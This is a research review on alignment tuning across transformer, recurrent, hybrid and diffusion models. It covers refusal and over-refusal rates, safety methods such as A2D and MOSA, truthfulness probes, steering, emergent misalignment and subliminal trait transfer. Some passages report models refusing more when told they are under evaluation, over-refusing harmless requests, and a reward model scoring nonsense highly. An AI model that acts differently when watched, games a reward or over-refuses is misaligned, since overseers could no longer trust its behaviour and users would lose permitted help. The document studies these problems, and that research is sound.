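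### Steering TESS 2 with a reward model

Public preference data can also influence a diffusion model without changing its weights. Tae and colleagues trained a separate reward model on public preference pairs and used it to steer TESS 2, their diffusion version of Mistral, during generation, a method they call reward guidance.

The reward model started as an ordinary Mistral 7B tuned on Tülu 2. One pass over the preference data trained it to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The dataset's name suggests it includes safety comparisons, but Tae and colleagues tested guidance only on AlpacaEval.

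In each round, the code converts TESS 2's token scores to probabilities and uses them to blend the tokens' embeddings, the numerical vectors that a network reads in place of words. If "good" has a probability of 0.7 and "great" has 0.3, the reward model receives a mixture of the two vectors in those proportions. The code then calculates how small changes in the token scores $\hat S$ would affect the reward $R$, and updates them:

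$$\hat S\leftarrow\hat S+\eta\,\nabla_{\hat S}R.$$

The update increases the score of "great" if giving it slightly more weight would raise the reward. The coefficient $\eta$ sets the strength of the guidance. TESS 2 can still change the whole answer in later rounds, whereas an autoregressive model cannot revise a token it has already written.

With $\eta=0.25$, guidance raised TESS 2's AlpacaEval score by about 3 points, closing only about a fifth of the gap to the autoregressive Mistral tuned on the same instruction data. Guidance also requires the reward model to share TESS 2's tokenizer and to run in every round, so each answer takes more computation.

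At much higher guidance strengths, the model produced nonsense, mostly rows of dashes, which the reward model still scored highly. The reward model was trained on real answers, so its scores are unreliable for text unlike them, and strong guidance pushes the answer towards such text. DPO has some protection against this because it measures every change against a reference model. In reward guidance, only the diffusion model's own predictions counteract the reward, and a large enough $\eta$ outweighs them.

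## Refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy after tuning on shared data

Open data has improved chat and instruction-following in recurrent, hybrid and diffusion models, but much less is known about its effect on alignment traits such as refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy. A search found no study that tuned a matched transformer and non-transformer on the same refusal data and then measured how both handled a substantial set of harmful and harmless requests. The best evidence on refusals comes from three diffusion models trained on the same safety dataset. On truthfulness, a matched recurrent model and transformer behaved almost identically after being trained to give wrong answers under a certain condition.

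### What refusal and sycophancy scores can hide

A refusal is an answer that declines a request. Harmful compliance is carrying out a request the model should have declined, and over-refusal is declining a harmless request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two common tests of over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench. Both use harmless prompts with risky-sounding wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

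Over-refusal can come directly from safety data. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that models learn to associate refusal with harmless cues in the training prompts as well as harmful ones. If "kill" appears mostly in training prompts paired with refusals, the model may also refuse a question about how to kill a Python process. Two architectures could learn different cues from the same records and still refuse the same number of harmful requests, so comparing them requires refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests.

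The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are detected. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports two refusal rates for the same LLaDA and Dream answers to unsafe XSTest prompts. Both models used a modified generation method called warm-up.

| Way of detecting refusals | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Matching typical opening phrases | 53.5% | 69.5% |
| WildGuard, a trained classifier | 97.5% | 91.5% |

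Dream appears 16 points more likely to refuse under phrase matching but 6 points less likely under WildGuard. A researcher who relied on phrase matching could mistake a difference in wording for a difference in safety.

Some judges also give credit for broken answers. *DiffuGuard* (2025) uses a judge prompt under which filler and irrelevant text count as a safe refusal, so a model that wrote only nonsense would get a perfect score. Diffusion models can fail this way because they sometimes fill an answer with end-of-text tokens.

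Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways researchers measure it, so two sycophancy scores may describe different behaviours. Even similar answers can have different causes. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examines three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the answers identified the mode with 57.8% accuracy, but the model's internal activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. Two architectures with the same sycophancy score could therefore respond differently to further training.

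### Recurrent and hybrid assistants

Existing safety tests show that models with recurrent layers can learn to refuse. Google's *RecurrentGemma* (2024) used human raters to compare two hybrid models with Mistral 7B Instruct, a transformer, on about 400 basic safety prompts. The 2-billion-parameter hybrid won 59.8% of comparisons and the 9-billion-parameter one won 59.9%. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models and ranked Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a hybrid, among the three safest, alongside two GPT-OSS transformers from OpenAI. None of these results isolates the effect of architecture or data, because the developers used different private tuning data.

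Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would allow a much better test because both were trained on the same refusals in Dolci. Merrill and colleagues published no safety scores for the hybrid, but there is some evidence of how post-training affected the transformer. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared the base and final Instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B on 20 items, each with three descriptions of the situation.

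| Description in the prompt | Change in refusals, points | Change in harmful compliance, points |
|---|---|---|
| A safety evaluation | +33.6 | −22.5 |
| Real deployment | +18.6 | −13.3 |
| Neutral | +21.8 | −13.2 |

Post-training raised refusals most when the prompt mentioned an evaluation. The exact sizes of the increases are uncertain because there were only 20 items, but the pattern suggests another way an average could mislead. Olmo Hybrid might refuse as often as Olmo 3 in a standard test but less often in real use, or the reverse.

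Researchers could also measure the effect of Dolci's refusals by tuning both base models with and without them. To build the dataset without refusals, they could follow *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which, before adding new safety data, removed every Dolci record derived from WildGuardMix and every answer that opened with a refusal. Removing only the named safety sets could miss refusals in ordinary chat data. Researchers could then test the tuned models as Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3, using the Tülu 3 safety suite and four additional benchmarks, including StrongReject, which measures answers to harmful requests.

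### How a diffusion model learns to refuse

When a training record answers a harmful request with "I can't help with that," an autoregressive model must predict the first word from the request alone. The words after "I can't" are easy to predict, so most of what the model learns about when to refuse comes from the first word or two.

A diffusion model such as LLaDA often sees part of the refusal during training. If "can't" is visible, the network can fill in the other words without judging whether the request is harmful. It has to rely on the request alone only when the code has masked the whole answer. At a masking rate of $t$, this happens with probability $t^n$ for an answer of $n$ tokens. The SFT loss multiplies each masked token by $1/t$, so the average weight of these predictions at any one position is

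$$\int_0^1\frac{1}{t}\,t^n\,dt=\frac{1}{n}.$$

The weight sums to 1 over all $n$ positions, the same as the weight on the first word in an autoregressive model. On average, the diffusion model therefore gets as much training as the autoregressive model in choosing an answer from the request alone, but that training is spread evenly over the answer. If the code pads an 8-token refusal to 80 tokens, nine-tenths of that training goes to end-of-text tokens. The model might therefore learn that harmful requests get short answers, as well as learning the words of a refusal.

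LLaDA can fill in an answer in any order, but in tests reported in *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025), it mostly worked from left to right. The model wrote 128-token answers to 50 prompts, and the average position it filled rose almost linearly from one round to the next, for both harmless and harmful prompts.

In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how long the effect of LLaDA's chat tuning lasts within an answer. They took harmful answers to 150 prompts from BeaverTails, an open safety dataset, and revealed them one token at a time. At each step, they compared the next-token probabilities of the chat model with those of the base model. The difference was large at the start and soon faded, whether they revealed tokens from left to right, by confidence or at random.

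Earlier research had found the same weakness in autoregressive models, whose safety tuning mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. This is modest evidence that refusal training has similar effects, including this weakness, in autoregressive and diffusion models. However, a diffusion model does not necessarily generate the beginning of an answer first.

### One safety dataset on three diffusion models

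Jeung and colleagues designed A2D to make a model stop wherever harmful text appears. Their example is a harmful answer that begins "To break into a car", with several later words masked. Ordinary SFT on this answer would train the network to restore the missing words. A2D trains it to put an end-of-text token in every masked position instead. For safe answers, including refusals, it still learns to restore the original words:

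$$y_j^*=\begin{cases}\text{end-of-text token}, & \text{if the answer is harmful}\\ y_j, & \text{if the answer is safe.}\end{cases}$$

Here $y_j^*$ is the token the network must predict at masked position $j$, and $y_j$ is the original token. Because masking is random, the network learns to recognise harmful text from many fragments. Ideally, the probability of the end-of-text token becomes an estimate of the chance that the text is harmful. If that estimate is 90%, all other tokens share the remaining 10%.

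The researchers compared A2D with three other ways of training LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream on BeaverTails data: SFT on refusals of harmful requests; SFT on safe, helpful answers only; and LLaDA 1.5's version of DPO, with safe answers as chosen and harmful ones as rejected. All four methods started from models already tuned for chat.

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to fixed prompts based on 160 requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It also gives the percentage of 70 long, harmless OR-Bench prompts that each model answered. A good assistant should score low on the first measure and high on the second.

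| Further training | LLaDA, harmful | LLaDA 1.5, harmful | Dream, harmful | LLaDA, harmless | LLaDA 1.5, harmless | Dream, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 12.7 | 0.2 | 55.7 | 45.7 | 14.3 |
| SFT on refusals | 5.0 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 28.6 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| A2D | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 47.1 | 54.3 | 12.9 |
| SFT on safe answers only | 44.0 | 45.6 | 31.5 | – | – | – |

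SFT on refusals reduced harmful answers in both LLaDA models, but LLaDA also answered fewer harmless prompts, 18 of 70 compared with 39 before this training. A2D reduced harmful answers further and caused less over-refusal, though LLaDA still answered six fewer harmless prompts than before tuning. Jeung and colleagues report no over-refusals with A2D on XSTest, so that test alone would not have revealed this drop.

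Dream scores almost perfectly for safety on the harmful prompts, but even before the extra training it answered just 10 of the 70 harmless ones. The warm-up method in *The Tokens Strike Back* lowered Dream's refusals of safe XSTest prompts by 35.4 points, so Dream had been refusing at least that share of them. Warm-up also raised harmful answers to unsafe prompts from 0.0% to 6.9%, so some of Dream's safety came from its general tendency to refuse.

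DPO on the same pairs cut LLaDA's harmful answers by 12.1 points and LLaDA 1.5's by 1.7, and it caused much more over-refusal in LLaDA 1.5. LLaDA 1.5 is LLaDA after preference training, so the two share an architecture. A gap of this size between a transformer and a diffusion model would therefore be poor evidence that architecture caused it, unless their earlier tuning also matched.

Training on safe answers alone tripled LLaDA's rate of harmful answers and raised Dream's from almost zero to 31.5%. Although none of the training records taught the models to help with a harmful request, they may have taught the models to answer every request. Anyone who tunes a diffusion assistant on an open instruction dataset with few refusals runs the same risk.

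A2D's advantage was larger in tests designed to force harmful text into an answer. Averaged over five kinds of test, most of them adversarial, A2D cut LLaDA's harmful answers from 60.2% to 6.8%, while SFT on refusals cut them to 51.5% and DPO to 21.6%. A2D also left LLaDA's general knowledge and maths scores almost unchanged. The end-of-text token seems important for this, because replacing it with a rare word or an unused symbol lowered the MMLU score from 63.2 to 55.3 and 60.5 respectively.

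Jeung and colleagues report 30,000 A2D training examples in the main text but 3,021 in the appendix, a discrepancy that anyone repeating the experiment would need to resolve first. They also adapted A2D to autoregressive models. This comes closer to testing one set of refusal data across architectures, but models from different families are not matched pairs, and A2D was designed around how diffusion models train.

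Safety instructions in the prompt can also cause over-refusal. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA refused 84.6% of harmless XSTest prompts when the prompt included a safety reminder. With DiffuGuard, a safeguard that changes how the model generates text, it refused 17.6%. But its GSM8K score was only 12.7 with DiffuGuard, compared with 80.4 with the reminder, so the lower refusal rate did not mean the model was more useful. A test of open refusal data should keep the system prompt and generation method fixed.

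### Placing refusals in the middle of an answer

Xie, Song and Luo found that LLaDA's refusals were more fragile when someone inserted text into the middle of an answer than at the beginning. Their method, MOSA, therefore targets the middle, training LLaDA to favour a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens.

For each harmful question, the code picks one refusal sentence $s^+$ and one harmful continuation $s^-$. It slides each sentence along the chosen stretch and finds the position where LLaDA gives it the highest log-probability. The reward is

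$$R=\max_k \ell_k(s^+)-\max_k \ell_k(s^-),$$

where $\ell_k(s)$ is the log-probability of sentence $s$ starting at position $k$. If the refusal's best value is −4 and the harmful sentence's best value is −10, the reward is 6. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version. Each refusal sentence ends with an end-of-text token, so even an answer that starts badly should stop early.

MOSA training used 3,000 harmful questions from SORRY-Bench, an open refusal benchmark, and took about 12 minutes on two GPUs. Xie, Song and Luo also trained a control version the same way, except that they rewarded refusals at the beginning of the answer. They report that MOSA substantially reduced harmful answers and largely preserved coding and maths ability.

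MOSA uses only the questions from an existing dataset and supplies its own refusals, whereas A2D keeps the dataset's harmful answers and changes what the model learns from them. In both cases the prompts carry over easily to a diffusion model, but the refusals seem to need more adaptation, at least if they are to hold throughout an answer.

### Truthfulness

A model can look truthful just by saying very little. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) tested LLaDA and Dream on writing long factual answers and extracted the individual claims.

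| Measure | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that were correct | 35.2% | 95.0% |
| Recall of expected facts | 26.4% | 6.6% |
| Median number of claims | 10 | 2 |

Dream's 95% is less impressive than it looks because the model refused nearly every request or returned nothing, which was very unusual compared with its autoregressive baseline. Dream also did better than LLaDA at rejecting questions about things that do not exist. It wrongly accepted 48.0% of them, compared with 87.1% for LLaDA. But it often rejected them with a stock refusal about medical safety, which suggests that over-refusal raised its truthfulness score.

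On short factual questions, LLaDA and Dream both refused only about 11% of the time, and they answered 4.7% and 6.8% correctly. The two models had different pretraining and tuning, so the effect of shared data cannot be determined from these scores. Hybrids converted from Llama 3.1 improved on TruthfulQA after DPO, which is better evidence about the effect of data, but the original transformer did not receive the same DPO.

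The best matched test of truthfulness is in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), which used a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer. Both were pretrained on the same text collection, SlimPajama. The paper trained each model on 11 sets of questions from an earlier study of transformers by Mallen and Belrose. The models were trained to answer correctly if a prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error if it mentioned Bob.

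The two architectures learned very similar behaviour. The published tables give AUROC scores for each model's own outputs on hard questions. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the Bob versions, Mamba's scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.91 across the 11 tasks, but differed from BTLM's on the same task by only 0.03 on average. In the Alice versions, the average difference was 0.02. This is fairly strong evidence for transfer in the third sense, in which the data produces the same behaviour, although these were narrow tasks with two possible answers rather than open conversation.

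Both models also retained information about the correct answer, even though training had changed their answers. Paulo and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on easy Alice questions and then applied them to hard Bob questions. A logistic regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM, and a probe based on differences between averages reached 0.78 and 0.75. Probes may therefore be able to detect false answers in recurrent models too.

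### Steering refusal and sycophancy

Paulo and colleagues also tuned Mamba and BTLM on OpenHermes 2.5, which makes the models a matched pair on an open instruction dataset. They then tested seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and willingness to accept correction. Every question had two possible answers, one of which displayed the behaviour. For each layer, the researchers calculated a steering vector,

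$$v=\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{behaviour}]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{no behaviour}],$$

where $h$ is the layer's activation at the answer letter. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely.

Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. For refusal and sycophancy, it had little or no effect in either. These results reveal little about what OpenHermes taught the models, because steering could have little effect on both a firmly sycophantic model and one that is never sycophantic. To measure the dataset's effect, researchers would have to compare how often each model agreed with a mistaken user before and after tuning.

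The researchers had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because their memory is compressed into a state. Changing the state did influence behaviour, but adding this to ordinary steering helped only slightly. Steering also had a weaker effect on refusal and sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model tuned on OpenHermes than in Llama 2 Chat. Llama 2 Chat was tuned on private data, so the difference could come from the data as easily as from the architecture.

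Later work found much stronger control over refusals in diffusion models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that steering along a single direction in the activations produced large changes in refusal, and that directions from English prompts also worked in Chinese and vice versa. The researchers could find this direction at template tokens that come before the user's request, because attention in a diffusion model lets tokens attend to later ones. An autoregressive model processes those tokens before it reads the request, so they cannot contain information about whether the request is harmful.

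The same direction had no effect in an autoregressive model. This suggests that steering vectors may not transfer between models, but it is little evidence about whether data can be reused, because two separately trained networks can represent the same behavior with different directions even if they learned it from identical examples.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared sycophancy in a Falcon hybrid and a Llama transformer. In the hybrid, a text classifier predicted sycophancy 8.7 percentage points better than probes of the activations passed between layers. The paper concluded that the hybrid keeps this information in its Mamba state. That is possible, but the study did not probe the state, and the probes' weaker results elsewhere do not prove that the state holds the information. The two models were also trained differently, so there is still no matched test of whether shared data makes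 a transformer and a non-transformer equally sycophantic.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow tuning

In transformers, training on a narrow set of bad answers sometimes causes misbehaviour on unrelated topics (emergent misalignment). A search found no study of this effect in a recurrent, hybrid or diffusion language model. The Bob experiment, in which Mamba gave wrong answers, does not count as one because it did not test whether the model also misbehaved on unrelated topics.

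Suitable data for such a test already exists. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tuned Olmo 3 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 14B Instruct on sets covering three domains and four tasks. Each set had 4,100 training examples and came in two versions, one with good answers and one with bad answers to the same prompts. Repeating this tuning on the DPO versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would keep most other factors equal. Olmo 3's final Instruct version would be a less suitable comparison because it also went through reinforcement learning.

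A negative result in Olmo Hybrid alone would mean little. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared after a model had learned the narrow task, and stopping training earlier often prevented it. An architecture that learned the task more slowly could therefore look safer after the same number of steps. Researchers should compare the models at several points in training, ideally at points where their accuracy on the narrow task is equal.

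Answer length could also create false differences. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in repeated cycles of bad and good training. But when they controlled for answer length, the apparently rapid recovery after good training largely disappeared. Controlling for length matters even more with diffusion models that train on padding, because shorter answers get more padding.

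## How the models that wrote the data affect a different architecture

GPT, Llama and Qwen models wrote most of the answers in the larger open datasets, and people wrote few of them. GPT models also supplied most of the ratings. These Llama and Qwen models are transformers, and OpenAI has described GPT-4 as one too. A recurrent or diffusion model trained on these datasets is therefore partly learning to imitate transformers.

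In SFT, imitation is literally the goal. If a teacher model with probabilities $p_T$ wrote the answers, the average loss of an autoregressive student is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(p_T)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T\,\|\,p_\theta\big).$$

The first term measures the randomness of the teacher's answers, which the student cannot change. The second is zero only when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher. A student that matched the teacher exactly would reproduce its frequent phrases and mistakes as well as its good advice. Real students fall well short of an exact match, and two architectures may fall short by different amounts.

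### Prompts, standards and answers

Suppose the prompt in a record is a request for a packing list with exactly five items, and GPT-4o wrote the answer. The record contains the prompt, the answer and an implicit standard for judging answers (the list must have five items). A developer can keep the prompt and the standard but replace the answer.

How useful a prompt is depends somewhat on the model being trained, because a model gains little from problems it already solves. For reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues had the model answer each problem eight times and dropped those it solved more than 62.5% of the time. The SFT version learned about equally well from problems filtered with its own answers and from problems filtered with the DPO version's answers. But these two versions are closely related, and prompts with long documents might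 be much harder for a recurrent model with poor recall.

The grading standard depends least on the model being trained. In the Olmo 3 maths data, a program simplifies the model's final answer and checks it against a reference, which works the same way for any architecture. For open-ended chat, a judge model, usually Qwen3 32B, gives a score between 0 and 1. The judge can grade text from any model, but the standard then includes one transformer's biases, such as a bias toward long answers.

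The particular answers probably depend most on the learner. An answer that improves one model can make another worse, even when both are transformers.

### The strongest model is not always the best teacher

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. They generated 31,600 examples with each version of their method and trained the same student, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, on each set. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on the reasoning tests that the student was meant to improve on. QwQ-32B belongs to the same model family as the student, so its answers may have suited that student especially well. The better teacher might be different for a student from another family.

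*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) found that stronger versions of GPT-3 were better teachers for a smaller GPT-3 model. The study also trained T5 models, transformers that read the prompt in both directions before writing. They did notably well with ordinary fine-tuning, and the paper suggests that left-to-right attention may limit reasoning when a model answers without intermediate steps. This is weak evidence that the way a student model reads could affect what it learns, because T5 differs from GPT-3 in many other ways.

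*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared a wider range of teachers, including GPT-OSS, which writes concise reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1, which writes in more detail. All five students came from the Qwen and LLaMA families. None of these studies trained both a transformer and a recurrent, hybrid or diffusion student on data from the same set of teachers, so Lambert's guess that Olmo Hybrid needs different teachers remains untested.

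Training on a stronger model's answers can make a model worse. Ettinger and colleagues took an early SFT version of Olmo 3 Think, which averaged 70.3 on ten tests, and continued SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2. Olmo's average fell to 64.5, and its score dropped on every test. The researchers suspect that its earlier training data had been better than Qwen's answers. But when they used the same answers as the chosen responses in preference pairs, the average rose to 72.9.

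### Learning from the difference between two answers

The rejected answers in those pairs came from Qwen3 0.6B, which averaged 35.1 on the same tests. The method assumes that the larger model's answer is usually better. Both models wrote out their reasoning for the Think data, but the team turned this off for the Instruct data.

The DPO loss explains how a model can gain from answers that would be poor targets for imitation. If $s$ is the scaled margin between the two answers, the gradient is

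$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-s)\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

Suppose the chosen answer is "The total is 12" and the rejected one is "The total is 15". An autoregressive model, whether transformer or recurrent, predicts the first three words from the same text for both answers, so the gradients from those words cancel and only the numbers affect the update. (With the length-normalised version of DPO, these gradients cancel fully only if the answers are equally long.) In a diffusion model, the network's input may include "12" or "15" while it restores "total", so the gradients from the shared words cancel only approximately.

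Habits that the two Qwen models share should partly cancel in a similar way. Qwen pairs may therefore transmit less of the writer's style than SFT on Qwen's answers would, which could make them easier to reuse on another architecture. But any consistent difference between the two models remains in the data, even if it is unrelated to quality. Before filtering, about a fifth of the pairs had a chosen answer at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one.

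*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect by training Llama 3.2 3B on answers with different numbers of bold headings.

| Training | Bold headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

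SFT moved the model towards using three headings. DPO trained it to prefer more headings, and it ended up using far more than any example in the data. How far a model exceeds its data could depend on its architecture as well as on the training settings, so two models could learn the same preference from the same pairs and still behave very differently.

Geng and colleagues also rebuilt the Tülu 3 preference data. They kept its prompts but replaced the chosen answers with ones from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected answers with ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They also omitted the GPT-4o ratings, which had cost about $10,000. An 8-billion-parameter transformer trained on the new data matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 tests. At least for this model, the original answers could be replaced as long as the new pairs differed usefully in quality.

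For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues compared several kinds of preference data on an early SFT version of the model.

| Preference data | Average of nine tests | MATH | BBH (reasoning) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 65.5 | 47.7 | 23.8 |
| Data from the previous Olmo generation | 55.5 | 71.3 | 55.6 | 35.2 |
| New answers, graded by GPT | 55.4 | 72.2 | 51.2 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weaker writers and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
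| Qwen pairs only | 57.6 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen pairs and graded pairs | 60.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 49.8 |

Making the rejected answers worse added two points to the average. The Qwen pairs raised the MATH score by 13.6 points, compared with 7.1 for the best graded pairs, but the two had almost the same effect on AlpacaEval. If a hybrid learned poorly from the Qwen pairs in particular, it should gain less in maths but about as much in chat, which is roughly what happened to Olmo Hybrid. Running DPO on the hybrid with each kind of pair separately would test this explanation.

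### Fixed and freshly sampled answers

Developers can also sample answers from the model they are training, rank them, and use the best and worst as a preference pair. These answers start out likely under the model, so DPO corrects things it would write. Prewritten answers from other models may be unlikely under the model being trained, but they can contain good ideas that it would rarely produce.

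Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, compared fixed and fresh answers to UltraFeedback prompts, training on both with DPO. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fresh answers gave higher AlpacaEval 2 win rates in maths (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), while fixed answers did better in creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Each category contains only part of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so these differences are less certain than the overall scores. Overall, fixed answers scored 27.9, fresh ones 27.3 and an equal mixture 29.4. The mixture's lead was larger when they started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, where it scored 20.6, compared with 14.2 for fixed answers and 15.2 for fresh ones.

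In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that whether fixed or fresh answers work better depends on the model being trained. They also used UltraFeedback prompts, and they ranked both kinds of answers with the same reward model. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Starting model | Starting score | Change with fixed answers | Change with fresh answers |
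|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.59 | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Zephyr 7B after SFT | 8.12 | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Zephyr 7B after one round with fixed answers | 20.77 | +3.00 | +12.51 |
| Phi-2 | 5.81 | +0.16 | −1.60 |

Zephyr benefited most from fixed answers at first and from fresh ones later. Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of preference training, in which a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, then high-quality answers close to its own. This explanation fits their data fairly well, but the Llama results in the two studies show that small changes in the model or reward model can also alter the ranking.

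All of these learners were transformers. If a hybrid gained more than a transformer from fresh answers, the reason might be that it was further along in preference training, as Zephyr was in its second round. Researchers would need to compare the two sources at several points in training before concluding that one architecture depends more on its own answers. Raje and colleagues found a large advantage for fresh answers when they trained a converted hybrid, but they did not train a transformer the same way.

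### Keeping the prompts and regenerating the answers

Someone tuning a new architecture with either DPO or reinforcement learning could keep an open dataset's prompts and grading rules but have the new model write the answers.

The Olmo 3 team has already used answers from an instruction dataset to help grade a model's new answers, rather than as text to imitate. GPT-4.1 rewrote Tülu 3 SFT records for clarity and extracted reference answers from them. During reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 wrote new answers to the prompts in these records, and a judge compared those answers with the references.

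In this training, each answer's reward is compared with the average for its group. If a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and three are correct, each correct answer gets $1-3/8=0.625$ and each wrong one gets $-0.375$. If all eight are wrong, the group provides no signal. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time ($0.99^8$), so regenerating answers works badly for skills the model barely has. Similarly, a model that almost never refuses dangerous requests gives the judge few refusals to reward.

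Fixed answers can provide that initial skill. On an Olmo 3 Think model, reinforcement learning directly after SFT raised the average score from 70.1 to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. These were single runs on a transformer, but they are a reason to keep some fixed data even when a model can write its own answers.

If a transformer and a hybrid each write their own answers, comparing them tests whether the same prompts and standards lead to similar behaviour. To separate this from the effect of the original answers, researchers could tune each model once on the original answers and once on its own, with the same number of examples and the same grader.

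### Hidden traits in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model's answers can transmit more than their visible content, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers and separators. A student model trained on the lists, without the instruction, becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

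The base model matters a great deal. As *Beyond Owls* (2026) summarises the original results, a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting weights. In a simplified version of their argument, the student starts with weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has weights $\theta_0+\Delta$, where the small change $\Delta$ includes its love of owls. On an unrelated prompt, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

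$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

Training the student to imitate the teacher on numbers therefore tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction, which can also give the student the teacher's preference for owls. The argument fails for a student with another architecture, because $\Delta$ does not correspond to any particular change in its weights.

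*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found supporting evidence in the models' activations. The researchers calculated a steering vector for each trait and tested whether adding it helped a model predict text written by a teacher with that trait. The vectors usually helped when the text came from the same model. But Olmo 3's vectors made Olmo 3 worse at predicting numbers Qwen2.5 had written with the same trait, which suggests a trait leaves different traces in different models' numbers.

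The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights. Training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher raised the student's rate of naming wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when training and testing used Qwen's standard system prompt. When the test omitted that prompt, the rate was only 12.9%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

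In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found subliminal learning when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small model. Some of the effect remained when the teacher and student had different base models. In this table, a control is a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, points |
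|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with the same pretraining text but different starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Subliminal learning does not strictly require a shared base model, but sharing one makes the effect much stronger. Tang and colleagues describe Pythia and OLMo as different architectures, though both are transformers. A search found no subliminal learning experiment with a recurrent, hybrid or diffusion student.

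Some of the signal in the teacher's number lists is simply how often each number appears, which another architecture might also learn. When Tang and colleagues replaced the lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students still showed 40–92% of the original effect, while OLMo students showed only 5–36%. Each student had the same base model as its teacher, so these tests do not establish that frequencies can carry a preference between different models.

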